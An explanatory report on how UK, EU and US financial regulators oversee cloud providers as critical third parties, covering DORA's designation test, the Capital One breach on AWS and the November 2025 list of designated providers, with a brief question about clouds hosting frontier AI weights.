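# Direct oversight of cloud providers as critical third parties in finance, and whether it would work for clouds that host frontier AI

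## Why financial regulators began to oversee cloud providers directly

Under direct oversight of critical third parties, financial authorities supervise certain suppliers of banks and insurers as well as the banks and insurers themselves. A third party here is a company that sells services to a financial entity (a bank, insurer, investment firm or other supervised firm) but is not itself authorised as a financial firm. Most of the debate concerns the hyperscalers, the few companies that sell cloud computing worldwide, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

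Europe now has two such regimes. The European Union's is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), under which European authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical in November 2025. The UK's is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury first used its power to designate suppliers under that Act in July 2026, when it designated four global cloud and technology companies with effect from 13 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). Before these laws, regulators in the EU and UK told banks how to manage their suppliers but had almost no authority over the suppliers themselves.

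### What a bank buys from the cloud

The Bank of England's *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* (2020) reports a survey of the 30 largest banks and 27 largest insurers that the Bank supervises. These firms mostly used the cloud to run software and to get extra processing capacity. To a lesser extent they rented infrastructure, meaning the servers, storage and networks on which a firm installs its own programs. Uses ranged from file sharing to fraud management. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Cloud use charted in UK financial services survey* that the banks had nearly 2,000 cloud applications between them and the insurers fewer than 100. The Bank thought that differences in reporting had probably distorted this gap.

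The cloud infrastructure market was already highly concentrated. As of 2020, more than 65% of UK firms used the same four providers, according to HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022).

Banks had good reasons to move to the cloud. *DP3/22*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, accepted that a cloud provider's systems can be more resilient than a bank's own, which often include old technology. A large provider also has security specialists that few banks can match, and can spread data and processing over several regions.

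The bank still has to do part of the security work, however. Cloud contracts follow a principle called shared responsibility, under which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs on it. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* sets out the division fairly precisely. When a bank rents a virtual server through EC2, Amazon's basic computing service, AWS looks after the building, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The bank must patch the operating system on its virtual server, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. The bank therefore has to fix any flaw in its copy of Linux, but only AWS can fix a flaw in the virtualisation layer.

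The division of responsibility between AWS and the bank depends on the product. On S3, Amazon's storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, and the bank only has to manage its data, choose encryption options and decide who can read which data. Customers' mistakes can be serious, as in the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One. But a bank that does everything right still depends on AWS to do its part, and AWS refers customers to its own compliance documents for information about that part.

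### Regulation through the customer

For years, financial regulators dealt with the cloud provider's side by giving instructions to the bank. In the UK, these instructions came from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA's *SS2/21*, which firms had to meet by 31 March 2022, covers outsourcing. It defines outsourcing as any arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself.

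The PRA relied mainly on banks' contracts with their suppliers. For important services, it expected these contracts to include rights of access, audit and information, terms on data security, and arrangements for business continuity and exit. An audit clause lets the bank, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier. An exit plan describes how the bank would move the work to another supplier or back in house without interrupting its own services. Banks also had to notify the PRA before entering an important outsourcing contract, but they did not need its approval.

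Beyond the contract terms, UK firms have a wider duty to identify the services whose disruption could harm customers or the financial system, set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each, and stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. Regulators call this operational resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption. The duty applies even where a bank relies on a supplier to deliver the service, so if a cloud provider failed, the regulator could take action against the bank.

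### Where that approach fails

One weakness of relying on firms' contracts with their suppliers is that smaller firms have little bargaining power. When the PRA consulted on its outsourcing rules, seven respondents described the difficulty of negotiating contracts that would satisfy it, and respondents pointed to the imbalance between smaller firms and dominant suppliers. One suggested that the PRA should ask for less. The PRA declined in its March 2021 policy statement, saying that weak bargaining power did not justify accepting terms below the legal standard and that clearer rules would help firms negotiate. Clearer rules may help a little, but a small bank still has to get these terms from a company that can do without its business.

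Financial entities often have trouble enforcing access and audit rights even when their contracts include them, according to recital 28 of the European Union's DORA. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, complained in 2021 that providers' power over terms could lead to "secrecy, opacity" and a failure to give customers the information they need to monitor risk. He added that regulators had seen some of this, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Bank of England says financial sector's reliance on cloud could be a threat to financial stability*.

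Even if every bank could inspect its provider at will, the inspections would largely duplicate one another. DORA's legislators counted about 22,000 financial entities in the EU. If one in twenty sent auditors to the same provider once a year, the provider would receive about three teams a day, asking much the same questions about the same systems. Each team would learn how its own firm depended on the provider but very little about how other firms did.

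Recital 88 makes a similar argument about public authorities. If many of them audited a provider with little coordination, the provider would face redundant requests and supervisors would still lack a complete view of the risk. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to banks, which are far more numerous and compete with one another. Banks can save effort by pooling some of the work, and DORA allows joint security tests under certain conditions, but pooling does not give them authority to order the provider to fix a problem.

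The lack of an overview matters because of concentration risk, the risk that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier. The PRA distinguished this from the risk that a single bank relies too heavily on one supplier, which the bank can at least try to manage. A bank may not know that it shares a dependency, because two suppliers with no visible connection may both rely on the same subcontractor. If the bank divides its work between those suppliers, it has spread its risk less than it thinks.

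Even a bank with perfect information would not have enough reason to act on it, because it does not bear the losses that a shared failure imposes on everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 banks run their payments on one supplier, which has a 2% chance each year of an outage lasting several days. An outage would cost each bank £10 million in compensation and lost business, and would cost the supplier £500 million in refunds and departing customers. Wages would also fail to arrive, shops would be unable to take payments, and firms that never dealt with the supplier would wait for money they are owed, with these outside losses totalling £4 billion. The supplier could cut the chance of an outage to 1% by spending £30 million a year on spare capacity and testing.

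| Who bears the loss | Loss in an outage | Yearly value of cutting the chance from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | £10 million | £100,000 |
| All 100 banks together | £1 billion | £10 million |
| The supplier | £500 million | £5 million |
| Everyone else | £4 billion | £40 million |

The improvement is worth making, since it costs £30 million and its total benefit is £55 million a year. But no single bank would contribute more than £100,000. If all 100 banks negotiated together, and the supplier added the £5 million that the improvement is worth to itself, they would raise £15 million, half the cost. Better contracts cannot close the gap, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the contracts. A regulator responsible for the whole system can take their losses into account and require the supplier to act.

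The result depends on the size of the outside losses. If they were £1 billion instead of £4 billion, the improvement would be worth £25 million a year and a regulator would be wrong to demand it. The case for direct oversight therefore depends on the judgement that a shared failure would do much more harm than the supplier and its customers would bear.

The same arithmetic shows how sensible decisions by individual banks can produce the problem. Suppose each bank previously ran its own data centre, with a 5% yearly chance of a comparable outage. Moving to the shared supplier cut each bank's risk by more than half, so a supervisor looking at one bank alone would see an improvement. Before the move, about five of the 100 banks would have an outage in a typical year, usually at different times. Now all 100 go down together, once in fifty years on average. Economists writing for VoxEU argued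 that the cloud lowers the everyday risk of individual firms but makes rare extreme events worse. They were most concerned about a large outage during a financial crisis, though they acknowledged that this combination is very unlikely.

### How the regulators changed their minds

The British authorities took about four years to reach this view. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, began monitoring the risk from outside suppliers in 2017 and from cloud providers specifically in 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In its November 2018 report, the committee noted that disruption at one provider, for example after a cyber-attack, could interrupt vital services at several firms. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the case for regulating cloud providers "considerable".

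The Financial Stability Board (2019), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, was less worried. In December 2019 it found no immediate threat to stability from financial institutions' use of the cloud, but warned that institutions and authorities might become less able to check whether a service met legal and regulatory requirements. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported in *FSB reports on financial stability implications of BigTech and cloud services* that the board also saw a danger that institutions would collectively spend too little on reducing risk where the division of tasks between provider and customer was unclear.

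In July 2021 the Financial Policy Committee observed that financial institutions had accelerated their cloud plans since the start of 2020. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority had only just strengthened their rules on outsourcing and resilience, but the committee concluded in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021) that growing reliance on a few providers could still increase the risk to financial stability without more direct oversight of those providers. It also cautioned that there were limits to what financial regulators could do alone, without a framework covering other sectors and, where appropriate, cooperation across borders.

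Regulators also lacked the legal tools. The PRA could already demand information from banks' suppliers, but only if a failure of the service, or the way the supplier provided it, was likely to seriously threaten the stability of the UK financial system. The procedure made the power impractical to use regularly, and the PRA could not use it to set standards or order tests. The Bank of England told Quartz that it made no formal on-site examinations of cloud providers (*The Bank of England has never inspected a cloud computing facility*), whereas the US Federal Reserve had visited Amazon's facilities. The British government announced plans for a new regime in June 2022, Parliament legislated in 2023, and the first designations came five years after the committee's conclusion.

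The EU moved on a similar timetable. In April 2019 its three supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, jointly called for a coherent approach to technology risk in finance. The European Commission proposed DORA in 2020, the Parliament and Council adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. The legislators considered capping how far financial entities may depend on a supplier, but decided against strict caps "at this stage" because these could hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. DORA therefore leaves the sector's dependence on a few suppliers largely in place and is meant to make those suppliers safer.

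Neither regime relieves the customer of its duties. The Financial Policy Committee said in October 2021 that firms would keep "primary responsibility" for the risks from their suppliers (reported in Insurance Journal, 2021), and the regulators repeated this when they set out their plans the following year. Under recitals 64 and 92 of the EU's DORA, a financial entity likewise stays fully responsible for its own obligations, and oversight of a critical supplier does not replace the entity's own monitoring. Without this principle, a bank could treat a supplier's designation as an official guarantee and stop checking, even though no regulator can patch the bank's servers or write its exit plan.

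The same question now arises for clouds that host frontier AI, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model) on infrastructure that other companies own and help to secure. If someone stole those weights, much of the harm could fall on people outside the contract between the developer and the cloud provider, so the two companies might have too little reason to pay for the protection that everyone else would want.

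## The United States: examining banks' suppliers, and the Capital One breach

American regulators have had direct authority over banks' suppliers for far longer than European regulators, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. Early versions of the Act barred a bank from hiring an outside company for certain services unless both assured the bank's supervisor that it could examine the work. Congress dropped this condition in 1978 and required banks to notify their supervisor instead, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

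### What the Act allows

The main provision today is 12 U.S.C. 1867(c). If a bank arranges for someone else to perform a service that the Act covers, the bank's federal supervisor may regulate and examine that work "to the same extent" as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise most other banks.

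Regulators can use this power without first designating a supplier, however few banks it serves. But the power covers only the services that the Act authorises, which Congress listed in the age of paper cheques. They include sorting cheques, posting interest, preparing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and similar work. The Act clearly covers a company that keeps a bank's ledger, but it is less clear whether it covers one that rents the bank an empty virtual server, since the bank does its own bookkeeping on that server. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), written with three other bank and fintech groups, lists uncertainty about which suppliers the Act covers as one obstacle to using it.

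Examination reports are confidential. The agencies normally send a supplier's report to banks that already have a contract with that supplier, so a bank still choosing a supplier cannot use the report to compare candidates. In November 2025 the OCC asked whether it should share parts of these reports with more of the banks it supervises, according to the law firm Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). The OCC has also proposed letting banks pass some confidential supervisory information to their service providers without asking first, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*.

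Examiners' power to give orders to a supplier is less clear. For enforcement purposes, the Act treats a bank service company, which banks own together, as a bank, but the clause on outside contractors has no equivalent sentence. The agencies may issue the regulations and orders they need to carry out the Act, but it is uncertain how far this lets them direct a technology company's engineering. As Covington noted, a separate law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, allows them to take enforcement action against independent contractors that "knowingly or recklessly" participate in certain unlawful conduct involving a bank. A supplier that was merely careless would not meet that standard.

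Regulators may not be able to use even their milder tools on suppliers. When examiners find a problem at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that management has to address. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors considered it legally unsettled whether the agencies could issue one to a supplier that is not a bank, though they did not think this would be an insurmountable problem.

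### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

In April 2019 examiners from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch visited an Amazon site in Virginia. The Risk.net article *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes the visit to AWS as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. Most of the public detail comes from a single Wall Street Journal report that other outlets summarised, so their accounts do not independently confirm it.

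The examiners focused on resilience and backup systems. Amazon let them read certain documents on its laptops while an employee accompanied them (The Daily Beast, *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*), but did not let them take anything away (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway*, 2019). When federal officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long (Banking Dive).

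Amazon had some reason to be careful, since documents describing a cloud's defences would help an attacker and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. Still, a bank could hardly set such terms for its own examiners, and the Act gives regulators the same access to work a supplier does for a bank as to work the bank does itself. If the report is accurate, that access was still open to negotiation when the supplier was Amazon. The Federal Reserve seems to have been undecided about its role. In November 2019, seven months after the visit, the Journal reported that the Fed was considering whether to begin examining companies that store banks' data, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. The Fed later began hiring more staff for such examinations.

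The visit also happened at about the time a former Amazon employee was breaking into data that Capital One stored on AWS. The examiners also regulated Capital One, and they appear not to have known of the attack, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. This is weaker evidence against supplier examinations than it may seem, because a team checking whether Amazon's data centres could survive a failure would have had no reason to look at how one customer had set up its firewall, though it might have found something relevant if it had examined Amazon's security defaults.

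### How the breach happened

The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada who held or had applied for Capital One credit cards, according to ORX News.

The attack exploited an error by the bank and a default setting in Amazon's product. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall on a server it rented from AWS, which let the attacker make the firewall send requests on her behalf. She used it to reach the metadata service, an internal address where a virtual server on AWS can get information about itself, including temporary credentials for other AWS services. By default, the metadata service answered any simple request from the server and had no further check to block requests triggered by an outsider. The credentials gave her access to the bank's stored data because Capital One had given the firewall wider permissions than it needed.

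Either company could therefore have stopped the attack. Capital One could have configured the firewall correctly or limited its permissions. AWS could have made the credentials harder to obtain, as it did in November 2019, about four months after the breach became public, when it released a second version of the metadata service. The new version requires software to first request a short-lived token, using a type of request that an attacker usually cannot send through a misconfigured firewall. But AWS kept the old version available and, for several years, left it on by default.

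### Who paid

In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes failures dating back to about 2015. The OCC found that Capital One had not properly assessed the risks before moving its systems to the cloud, and that its controls against data loss, its handling of security alerts and some of its network security controls were inadequate. It also found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and that when they did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold management accountable.

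The findings are about how the bank managed its move to the cloud, and the OCC treated that as an unsafe or unsound practice. They do not mention the attack or name any cloud provider. In its announcement, the OCC (2020) added that the bank had been slow to correct the deficiencies, though it gave the bank credit for notifying customers and for its remediation work.

*OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, called this the first significant penalty on an American bank for a data breach. But it came to about 75 cents per person affected, and the money went to the US Treasury. Capital One reported spending more than that, over $100 million, on its response and faced dozens of lawsuits, according to ORX News. The Federal Reserve also ordered the bank's parent company to improve its risk management, according to Reg Report's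 *Capital One hit with $80 million civil money penalty* (2020).

Banking regulators did not penalize AWS, and their orders required nothing of it. The company did face some legal risk, because customers sued Amazon as well as Capital One. The OCC reserved the right to act against "institution-affiliated parties", a legal category that can include contractors. To use that power against AWS, the OCC would have had to show that the company knowingly or recklessly took part in the bank's unsafe practices. That would have been difficult to show from a default setting that customers could read about and work around.

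### Who could have prevented it more cheaply

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued in October 2019 that Amazon shared the blame, because Google and Microsoft had already protected their equivalent services against this type of attack. They asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate. Amazon attributed the breach to the bank's firewall error and overly broad permissions.

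One way to judge the dispute is to ask which company could have avoided the loss at the lower cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 customers use the metadata service and each would have to spend $10,000 checking its firewalls and permissions. AWS could instead spend $5 million on a safer version and switch the old one off for everyone. Each customer would then have to spend $2,000 updating its software.

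| Approach | Cost if all 20,000 customers hold sensitive data | Cost if only 2,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with sensitive data protect themselves | $200 million | $20 million |
| AWS switches everyone to the safer version | $45 million | $45 million |
| AWS offers the safer version and customers with sensitive data adopt it | $45 million | $9 million |

If every customer needs the protection, AWS can provide it far more cheaply than customers can. If only a tenth of them need it, forcing every customer to switch costs more than twice as much as leaving that tenth to protect themselves, because most of the money goes on rewriting software that was never at serious risk. Offering the safer version as an option never costs more than forcing the switch, and AWS did roughly this after the breach.

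However, an optional security upgrade works only if the customers who need it adopt it, and a bank that misconfigures its firewall and neglects its alerts is also likely to miss the upgrade. This is the best argument for changing the default, because a safe default protects customers who are not paying attention.

The case against Capital One is also strong. AWS's terms made customers responsible for their own firewalls and permissions under the principle of shared responsibility. A bank of this size could afford staff who understood what that meant. The OCC found years of weak management. A safer metadata service would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have fixed the bank's internal audit or its handling of alerts.

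The OCC's case was against Capital One, and its order contains no finding about AWS, so the bank's fault does not settle whether AWS should have acted sooner. The fairest reading is that Capital One was at fault and that AWS could also have reduced the risk at modest cost. The fine gave banks a reason to improve their controls, but it gave AWS only an indirect reason to improve, since customers might demand better defaults or move elsewhere. AWS did improve its product without an order from a banking regulator, after the breach and while senators were calling for an investigation.

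A regulator with power over both companies could have required AWS to offer the safer version and banks to turn it on. American regulators could already require banks to turn it on through ordinary bank supervision, but it remains uncertain whether they could require AWS to offer it under the 1962 Act.

### What regulators have done since

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Cloud Report*, from February 2023, examined how the financial sector used the cloud but imposed no new requirements. It found that financial firms needed more visibility, staff support and help with cyber incidents from their cloud providers, according to the press release *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023). The department also set up a committee of regulators to continue the work. In May, the U.S. Treasury Department (2023) set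 out to determine whether existing powers over cloud providers were sufficient and accounted for risks to the whole system.

Three years later, the Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors were still asking the bank regulators to say whether their powers were adequate and, if not, to take the matter to Congress. The groups cited a shortage of examiners and the difficulty of examining large technology companies under a system built for banks, and did not recommend relying on the Act immediately. But they argued that many of the obstacles were matters of priority. More than 4,000 banking organisations already have to oversee their suppliers, with much less bargaining power than the agencies, and there are few large cloud and AI companies. The groups also suggested that regulators could influence suppliers without opening an examination, by making it known that repeatedly refusing banks'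 reasonable requests might lead to one. The groups are not neutral, because banks would benefit from shifting some of this burden to the government, but their comparison of numbers is fair.

Recent action has focused on core providers, the companies that run basic systems such as account management and payments for small banks. In its November 2025 request for information, the OCC (2025) cited a survey in which the three largest core providers served more than 70% of American depository institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%.

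In September 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued a joint statement on core providers. When deciding whether to add a provider to their examination programme, the agencies will consider how openly it shares information, whether its contracts make it hard for banks to leave, and how well it maintains its technology. They may also take enforcement action directly against a provider by classing it as an institution-affiliated party, according to The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight*. The OCC left open the use of the same category in the Capital One order.

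At the same time, the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on how banks manage suppliers with a looser version, under which examiners would defer more to a bank's own judgement of which relationships are risky. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) described the combination as relaxing demands on banks while creating a more direct enforcement tool against the few core providers that banks cannot easily avoid. The guidance is not yet final, and the agencies extended the comment period in November 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

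The hyperscalers are largely outside this new effort. In its 2025 request, the OCC classed cloud processing, cloud storage and AI as "other essential" services, separate from core ones. The joint statement covers only core providers to small banks. Regulators still oversee AI suppliers mainly through the banks that use them. In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks how they oversee AI vendors and subcontractors, and what they would do if a system failed, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

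## The EU's DORA: how critical providers are chosen

Under DORA, the EU authorities can directly oversee a supplier only after they designate it as a critical ICT (information and communication technology) third-party service provider (CTPP). American regulators, by contrast, can examine any company that does covered work for a bank without designating it first. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) decide which suppliers to designate: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). If they don't designate a supplier, financial regulators still have to reach it mainly through its customers.

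### From the registers to the list

Each financial entity keeps a register of information, which records its contracts for technology services, and reports it to its national supervisor. The national supervisors pass the registers to the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which combine them, according to the ESAs' guide to the regime, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025). The combined registers show how many firms depend on the same supplier and how large those firms are.

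For the first round, national authorities had to submit the registers by 30 April 2025, and the ESAs planned to tell providers the results by July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs provide a roadmap towards the designation of CTPPs under DORA* (2025). The ESAs can also use other data they have, which gives them some protection against incomplete or wrong registers.

Under Article 31 of DORA, the Lead Overseer, the ESA that will be responsible for the provider, then notifies the provider of the result. The provider has six weeks to object in a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer must consider it and may ask for more information. The ESAs make the final decision through their Joint Committee, on the recommendation of the Oversight Forum, which includes a senior representative from each member state. Oversight must start within a month of the provider being notified of its designation,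 and the provider must tell its financial customers that it is now a CTPP. The ESAs publish the list of CTPPs and must update it every year.

### The two-step test

Article 31(2) contains four criteria, and the ESAs have to take all of them into account:

- how much a large-scale failure of the provider would disrupt financial services, given the number of its customers and the value of their assets;
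- how important those customers are to the financial system;
- how far financial entities rely on the provider, directly or through subcontractors, for critical or important functions, which are broadly those whose disruption would seriously harm a firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations;
- how hard it would be to replace the provider.

These criteria are broad, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turned them into a two-step test with 11 indicators. The first step uses six quantitative indicators to narrow thousands of suppliers to a group for closer study.

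| First-step indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of the financial entities in a category, such as banks or insurers, that use the provider | At least 10% |
| Share of that category's total assets held by the provider's customers | At least 10%, in the same category |
| Systemically important banks among the customers | One global one, or three others, or one other with an importance score above 3,000 |
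| Other systemically important financial entities among the customers | One market infrastructure, such as a clearing house, or three firms of other kinds |
| Share of a category for which no other provider has the capacity to supply the same service | At least 10%, or the provider meets the next threshold |
| Share of a category that would find it very difficult to move the service elsewhere | At least 10%, or the provider meets the previous threshold |

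A provider must pass every part of the first step to reach the second. On a literal reading, a company serving several systemically important banks would fail if it had no systemically important customers outside banking.

The indicators count only services that support critical or important functions, so storing training videos for every bank in Europe would add nothing to a cloud provider's score. The Commission built this condition into the first step, so the criterion on critical functions has no separate threshold there. The results therefore depend partly on how financial entities classify their own functions. If two banks run the same fraud-detection software on the same cloud and only one classifies the function as important, only that bank counts towards the provider's share.

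In the second step, the ESAs consider five questions that call for judgement:

- How badly would customers suffer if the service stopped, and how many of them?
- How far does the provider depend on the same subcontractors for important services?
- How closely do the systemically important customers depend on one another and on other financial entities?
- Is the service critical to what the customers do?
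- Are there real alternatives, given the number of competitors, the provider's market share and the complexity of its technology?

The second step has no thresholds and no formula for combining the answers. A provider that knows enough about its customers can use the first step's thresholds to work out whether it is likely to pass that step, but it can only guess at the result of the second.

### A worked example

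Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks with total assets of €40 trillion. An invented company, Northcloud, runs payment systems for 600 of them, which together hold €6 trillion. All 600 treat payments as a critical function. Northcloud therefore serves 12% of banks, holding 15% of bank assets, and passes both size tests.

The provider's customers include four banks that national authorities class as systemically important, and the test for banks requires only three. It also passes the test for customers outside banking, because it supplies a clearing house that the authorities have identified as systemic.

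The remaining question is how easily customers could leave. Other companies have enough capacity to take on most of the work, and only 200 banks (4% of the total) have no alternative. But 540 banks (10.8%) would find it very difficult to move because they have built their own software around Northcloud's. That share is just high enough for Northcloud to pass the first step.

In the second step, the ESAs find that most of Northcloud's customers could not process payments for more than a few hours without it. The four large banks all use the same clearing house, so trouble at one could spread to the others. Only two competitors offer a comparable service, and Northcloud rents its data centres from a company that also supplies both of them. The ESAs would probably designate Northcloud. If its customers could run payments on their own backup systems for a week, the ESAs might decide not to designate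 it, even with the same percentages.

Small changes to the first-step figures can also change the result. The next table shows Northcloud as described, Northcloud with fewer banks that would find it very difficult to leave, and two other invented suppliers. In every row, the number of banks with no alternative provider is assumed to be too low to meet that threshold.

| Supplier | Share of banks served | Share of bank assets | Share of banks that would find it very difficult to leave | Passes the 10% tests? |
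|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcloud | 12% | 15% | 10.8% | Yes |
| Northcloud, if 400 banks would find it very difficult to leave | 12% | 15% | 8% | No |
| A supplier to the ten largest banks only | 0.2% | 40% | 0.2% | No |
| A supplier to many small banks | 30% | 6% | 25% | No |

Northcloud fails the test in the second row even though two-thirds of its customers would struggle to leave. The threshold is a share of all banks, including those that have never used the provider, so a provider just above the 10% size threshold passes only if nearly all its customers would struggle to leave. A provider serving 40% of banks would pass if a quarter of its customers would struggle to leave.

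The third row is more worrying. A failure at a company that ran payments for the ten largest banks would seriously threaten the financial system, yet the company would not pass the test because it has so few customers. It could still qualify through another category, perhaps a small one. If a category had only eight firms in the EU, a single customer would be 12.5% of them, although that customer would also need to hold at least a tenth of the category's assets. But the rule would wrongly exclude a company that served only those banks.

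### Exempt suppliers and volunteers

DORA exempts four groups of suppliers from designation. They include financial entities that provide technology to other financial entities, and companies that provide it only within their own corporate group. National supervisors are supposed to consider the risks from both when they supervise the financial firms involved. DORA also exempts providers that other authorities already oversee to support the tasks of Europe's central banks. The European Supervisory Authorities give SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, and the settlement company Euroclear as examples.

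The last exemption is for providers that work in only one member state and serve financial entities active only there. Leaving local suppliers to local authorities makes sense for an EU-wide regime, but such a supplier could be vital to its own country, for example if it ran the accounts of every small savings bank there. Its national supervisor would have to deal with it under national law or through the banks' contracts.

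A provider that is not on the list can apply to any of the three ESAs to be added. It pays a fixed fee, and the ESAs must decide within six months. A further delegated regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2025), requires the applicant to supply the information needed to show that it is critical. Applicants must meet the same criteria as other providers, so this route mainly helps a company that the registers have missed or whose business has recently grown.

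Designation as a CTPP brings more supervision and yearly fees that cover its cost, but a company may still ask for it, partly because it can help with sales. ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026), an article in a Portuguese news outlet that draws on company statements, presents the designation of Deutsche Telekom as strengthening the position of its subsidiary T-Systems as a trusted supplier to banks. Customers should be careful with this kind of claim, because the ESAs designate a provider based on how much harm its failure would do, not how well it is run, so a badly run company with enough large customers would also qualify.

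### Choosing the Lead Overseer

A provider's Lead Overseer is the ESA whose sector accounts for the largest share of the total assets of all the financial entities that use the provider. If Northcloud had no large customers outside banking, the EBA would become its Lead Overseer.

Unlike the first-step test, this calculation includes customers that use the provider for minor tasks. If insurers with €8 trillion in assets used Northcloud only to store old documents, their assets would still exceed the banks' €6 trillion. EIOPA would then lead oversight of a company whose main risk was to bank payments.

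The mismatch would probably matter less than it appears to, because since October 2024 the three ESAs have pooled their oversight staff in a joint operation under one director. The Lead Overseer formally adopts the decisions about a provider, but specialists in bank payments could work on Northcloud whichever ESA was Lead Overseer.

### The list of November 2025

The ESAs published their first list on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they followed the process the rules require: they collected the registers, assessed the providers with national authorities, and heard objections before deciding. The table below sorts the 19 companies on the list by main business. The legal names come from ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), and the grouping mostly follows the descriptions in RegTech Analyst's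 *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.

| Main business | Legal entity on the list |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl; Google Cloud EMEA Limited; Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited |
| Other cloud and business software | Oracle Nederland B.V.; SAP SE |
| Data centres | Equinix (EMEA) B.V.; InterXion HeadQuarters B.V. |
| Telecoms and networks | Colt Technology Services; Deutsche Telekom AG; Orange SA |
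| IT services and consulting | Accenture plc; Capgemini SE; International Business Machines Corporation (IBM); Kyndryl Inc.; NTT DATA Inc.; Tata Consultancy Services Limited |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg L.P.; Fidelity National Information Services, Inc. (FIS); LSEG Data and Risk Limited |

Only three of the 19 are hyperscalers, although the debate before DORA was largely about them. Six are IT services companies, which build and run systems for banks, often on another company's cloud. A bank could therefore depend on several CTPPs for one service. For example, Accenture might manage software that runs on AWS and connects to the bank through Colt's network.

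The list gives only the companies' names. It omits how each one scored, which services made it critical and which ESA is its Lead Overseer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Orange, for instance, passed easily or narrowly, or check whether the ESAs treated similar companies alike.

DORA requires the ESAs to update the list of critical providers every year but sets no date for doing so, and they do not seem to have published a revised list by early December 2026. A Reuters report carried by CNA on 2 December, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, still referred to the 19 firms named the year before. None of them is purely an AI company, though officials quoted in the report expected that to change.

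### Parent companies and European subsidiaries

According to their guide, the ESAs designate the parent company where applicable, so that they can oversee all the subsidiaries that provide the relevant services. For example, they listed Deutsche Telekom, and through it they can also oversee T-Systems, which sells cloud services to banks. For IBM and FIS, they likewise listed the American companies.

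For the hyperscalers, the ESAs named the European companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, not their American parents. This could not have helped them avoid designation, because DORA applies the designation criteria to the services of the whole group. It could matter more afterwards, when the overseers want to ask about software designed and maintained elsewhere in the group. Authority over a parent extends to its subsidiaries, but not automatically the other way round.

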